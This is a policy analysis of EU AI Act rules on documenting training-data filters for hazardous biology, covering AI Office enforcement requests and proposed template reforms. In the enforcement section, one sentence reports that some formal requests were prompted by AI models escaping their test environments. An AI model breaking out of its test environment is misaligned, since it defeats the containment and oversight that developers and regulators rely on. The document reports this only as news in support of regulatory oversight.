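Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, it must include the type and origin of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected them, and the number of data points. It must also cover curation methods, such as cleaning and filtering, and measures for detecting unsuitable data sources. Providers don't have to publish this documentation, but according to the European Commission, they supply it to the AI Office and national authorities on request.

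Annex XI requires providers to document how they filter training data, and it does not limit this to the filtering of illegal content. A filter that removes lawful virology papers is a method of curation, so the technical documentation should describe it, even though the public summary does not have to.

The file may still fall well short of the seven facts needed to judge a filter. A provider can hardly describe its method without saying something about what it was looking for, and an honest description would probably mention the training stages. But the annex does not list the amount removed, the error rates or the effect of filtering on the model, and it requires information only as appropriate to the model's size and risk profile. A provider might write one sentence about a classifier and add more only if asked.

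Companies that build a model into their own products are entitled to a shorter account under Annex XII. The annex also lists curation methods, but it lets the provider protect confidential information. A firm that makes hospital software could therefore learn more about a filter than a biosecurity researcher who relies on the public summary.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that independent experts drafted the code and that its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

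The transparency chapter includes a standard form for the Annex XI documentation. The form has one field for a general description of how the provider turned raw data into training data, and another for methods of detecting data sources that are unsuitable given the model's intended use. The examples of unsuitable data are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and unlawfully processed personal data. The list is open-ended, so hazardous biology could count as unsuitable, but a provider that followed the examples closely might not think to mention it.

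The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and gives the filtering and cleaning of training data as an example of a safety measure. Signatories can choose other measures, but they must describe the ones they choose in a Model Report and give it to the AI Office around the time of release, without waiting for a request. The risks they must assess include cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, so a signatory that relies on a hazardous-data filter to control one of these risks should describe the filter in its report.

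| | Public summary | Annex XI documentation | Model Report under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | AI Office and national authorities | AI Office |
| When they receive it | By the model's release | On request | Around the model's release |
| Models covered | All general-purpose models | All except exempt open-source models | Signatories' models with systemic risk |
| Filtering covered | Removal of illegal content | Curation methods, including filtering | Safety measures, which may include filtering |
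| Amount removed and error rates | Not requested | Not listed | Not specifically listed |

Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. They also count Meta as a signatory, although Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act but has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

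Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code leaves too much to the companies. The Code identifies the steps at which companies must disclose something, but they decide what is relevant and how to describe it. This criticism applies well to filters. O'Brien and his co-authors tried two very different thresholds for their classifier, and no experiment could have determined which was right, because the answer depends on how much harmless biology one is willing to lose. A company could report its classifier to the AI Office without defending its choice of threshold.

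She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make such judgements. Developers would report what they decided at each point and why. They could still set the threshold themselves, but officials could compare different companies' reasons.

### Open-source models without a file

Some open-source models need a public summary but no Annex XI file. As Arab 48 points out, this exemption in Article 53(2) does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

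OpenAI probably doesn't have to keep an Annex XI file on gpt-oss, even though it has publicly claimed a biosecurity filter for the model. It released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Training the larger version would have taken about 7.6 × 10^24 operations even if every chip had run at full speed, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. OpenAI would have to keep the file if the Commission designated gpt-oss as a systemic risk on other grounds. It must still publish a summary in either case, and the AI Office can ask about that.

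Missing documentation would matter less for Apertus or SmolLM3, because outsiders can download much of their training data. The exemption is harder to defend for a model whose parameters are public but whose training data is not. Attackers can retrain such a model, outsiders can't inspect what the developer removed, and the regulator may have no documentation.

### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

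A filter's error rates could count as additional information. This is easy to argue for a model with systemic risk, because the provider has a duty to reduce that risk and a filter with low recall may not do so. For other models, it is harder to say which duty the error rates would help to assess.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can request access through an API (a way for software to send questions to the model) or other technical means, including source code, but the article doesn't mention training data. With the model's parameters, officials could run the test that O'Brien and his co-authors used to tell suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. To see the data, they would probably have to use Article 91 again.

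The AI Office can't simply inspect a provider's premises to see what the summary leaves out. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises for certain AI systems, but not for the models themselves. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* reports that the Commission can use such powers only when it acts as a market surveillance authority, a body that enforces product rules.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to correct a breach, for example by completing a deficient summary. In serious cases involving systemic risk, it can restrict or withdraw a model. It probably couldn't order a provider to describe a weapons filter in its summary, because omitting that description is not a breach.

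Outsiders have limited ways to prompt any of this. According to Mondaq, companies that build on a model have a statutory right to complain to the AI Office. Biosecurity researchers don't have that right. They can only write to the office, as anyone can, or try to interest the Commission's scientific panel of 60 experts, which can formally alert the office to systemic risks.

### Enforcement so far

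The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible, at least for the first batch, because Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner.

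Accounts also differ on how many companies were contacted. Euractiv and Mondaq say more than 30 companies received questions about copyright or training summaries. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission gave the same figure on 1 September for requests on safety and copyright together. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later gave figures of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright and training data.

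Virkkunen's breakdown is probably right, since it roughly matches the Commission's total. It also makes the AI Accountability Lab's lists look more complete, because they could have included all of about 20 recipients without summaries, but not all of 30.

Euractiv reports that the requests about training data went to companies that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. According to Mondaq, these requests were for detailed summaries and an explanation of how each company complied with copyright rules. The safety requests covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release.

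Neither set of questions covers hazardous-data filtering. Filtering is a safety measure applied to training data, but the questions about training data were asked for copyright purposes, and none of the safety topics Virkkunen described involves training data. In an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she did warn that powerful models might one day help people develop biological weapons.

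In mid-September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) described formal requests prompted by models that had escaped their test environments. These may have been the August requests or new ones. It also reported that the Commission was building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

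The results are still largely unknown. On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request doesn't establish a breach. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says a Commission spokesman declined to give details of what companies had provided. On 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab wrote that the AI Office was "currently investigating" compliance on summaries. The Lab cites Euractiv, so it may mean the August requests, not a separate inquiry. None of these accounts mentions a fine or an order to correct a summary.

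The requests may still have had some effect. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent joined the companies with summaries between August and December, but it isn't public whether the AI Office had written to them.

The AI Office has about 125 staff, AFP reports. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, and Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab both say it needs more people. Given the small staff and the dozens of missing summaries, officials understandably started with the companies that had filed nothing.

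### Has the Commission revised the template?

The Commission said in paragraph 34 of the notice that it would review the template where necessary, possibly even before enforcement began. It doesn't seem to have revised the template. Its website still offered the version of 24 July 2025 at the end of May 2026, and the AI Accountability Lab's page in December describes revision only as intended "with time".

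Blankvoort and colleagues made six recommendations for a revision. They want:

- more structured questions about the document itself, such as its version and date
- a field that says whether the model is new or modified, and where to find the original model's summary
- a fuller guide to what belongs in each field
- tests of the fields with the people meant to use them
- links to duties under other laws, such as data protection
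- a central portal for all summaries, with an online form for filling them in

None of these is about hazardous data, though some would help. For instance, if the Commission tested the form on biosecurity researchers, it would learn that section 3.2 doesn't answer their questions.

### Should there be a field for safety filtering?

The simplest change would be to add a field where providers state whether they removed lawful but hazardous material, on which subjects and at which training stages. At present, a company with a thorough filter and a company with none can file the same summary. With this field, their summaries could match only if one of them gave a false answer, which the AI Office could act on.

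A company might object, on a reasonable reading of Article 53(1)(d), that the Act requires a summary of the content *used* for training, not the content filtered out. But section 3.2 already asks how providers remove illegal content, so the Commission evidently thinks a summary can cover some removals. The Commission would still have to tie the new field to a right under EU law, and the most likely one, researchers' freedom of science, is a fairly weak basis.

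The answers might also be useless. Microsoft answered section 3.2 with 13 words about following the law. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the template's narrative format made summaries hard to compare. Tick-boxes would avoid some of that difficulty. A provider could tick biology, chemistry, nuclear material and cyberattack separately, then tick pre-training or post-training for each. Such general answers would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker or a competitor.

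I suspect companies would also feel pressure to tick the box. A "no" looks careless, even if the company has good reasons to keep biology content in the training data and control who can use the model.

 

The field would still not show how much material the filter removed.

### Should providers report how much they removed?

Open Future wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and objects that the Commission settled for broad ranges. A natural addition would be the share of all documents that a provider's safety filter removed. Without a breakdown by source, this figure would tell competitors little about the provider's mix of data, but readers could at least distinguish a filter that removed 0.01% of documents from one that removed 8%.

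The figure would be easy to misread, partly because it depends on whether a company filters before or after removing duplicates. In a hypothetical collection of 1 billion web documents, 400 million are duplicates. A company that filters first removes 10 million documents, or 1%. If hazardous pages are copied more often than most, those 10 million might include only 3 million distinct documents. A company that removes duplicates first would then filter out 3 million of the remaining 600 million, or 0.5%. Both companies would end up with the same 597 million documents.

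Requiring companies to report how much they remove could also encourage crude filters, because deleting more looks safer. The Commission could require error rates as well, but each company would measure them on documents it chose itself. A common test set would make the rates comparable, but someone would have to assemble hazardous documents, or close substitutes for them, and keep them secure.

### A central register

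A register would be the easiest of these changes to make. The Commission says in paragraph 24 of the notice that it aims to offer the template as an online form, and a register could publish the completed forms. Anyone could then compare a company's answers from one model to the next, and an author or researcher who found no entry would know they hadn't just overlooked it.

The AI Office would have to maintain the register with its small staff, and some readers might mistake a listing for approval. A clear notice that the entries were unverified would deal with that confusion. For hazardous data, though, the register would mostly help readers find statements that are themselves vague.

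### Could an outside auditor vouch for a filter?

An independent auditor could examine the filter and the data in private, then publish a short statement of what the filter targeted, which stages it covered and how much it missed. For closed models, this may be the only way to give the public independently tested information about the filter without releasing the data.

There are some precedents for giving outsiders access to AI laboratories. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading laboratories, and that Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators. She doesn't say whether either plan would include access to training data.

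She also warns that outside experts still judge a company by the company's own standards. An auditor could truthfully certify that a filter caught 95% of hazardous documents even if the company counted only papers on a few dozen viruses as hazardous. If the company chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would face little pressure to question that definition.

The 10,000 hours of reading in the earlier example would also take about six people a year, and they would need to know enough virology to recognise a dangerous paper. Few people do, and the audit would give them a concentrated supply of material that others are trying to keep scarce.

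Without changing the template, the AI Office could use Article 91 to ask the provider of a model with systemic risk how it defined hazardous data, what error rates it measured and on which documents. The Office's own experts could then review the answers, though the public might never learn the result.
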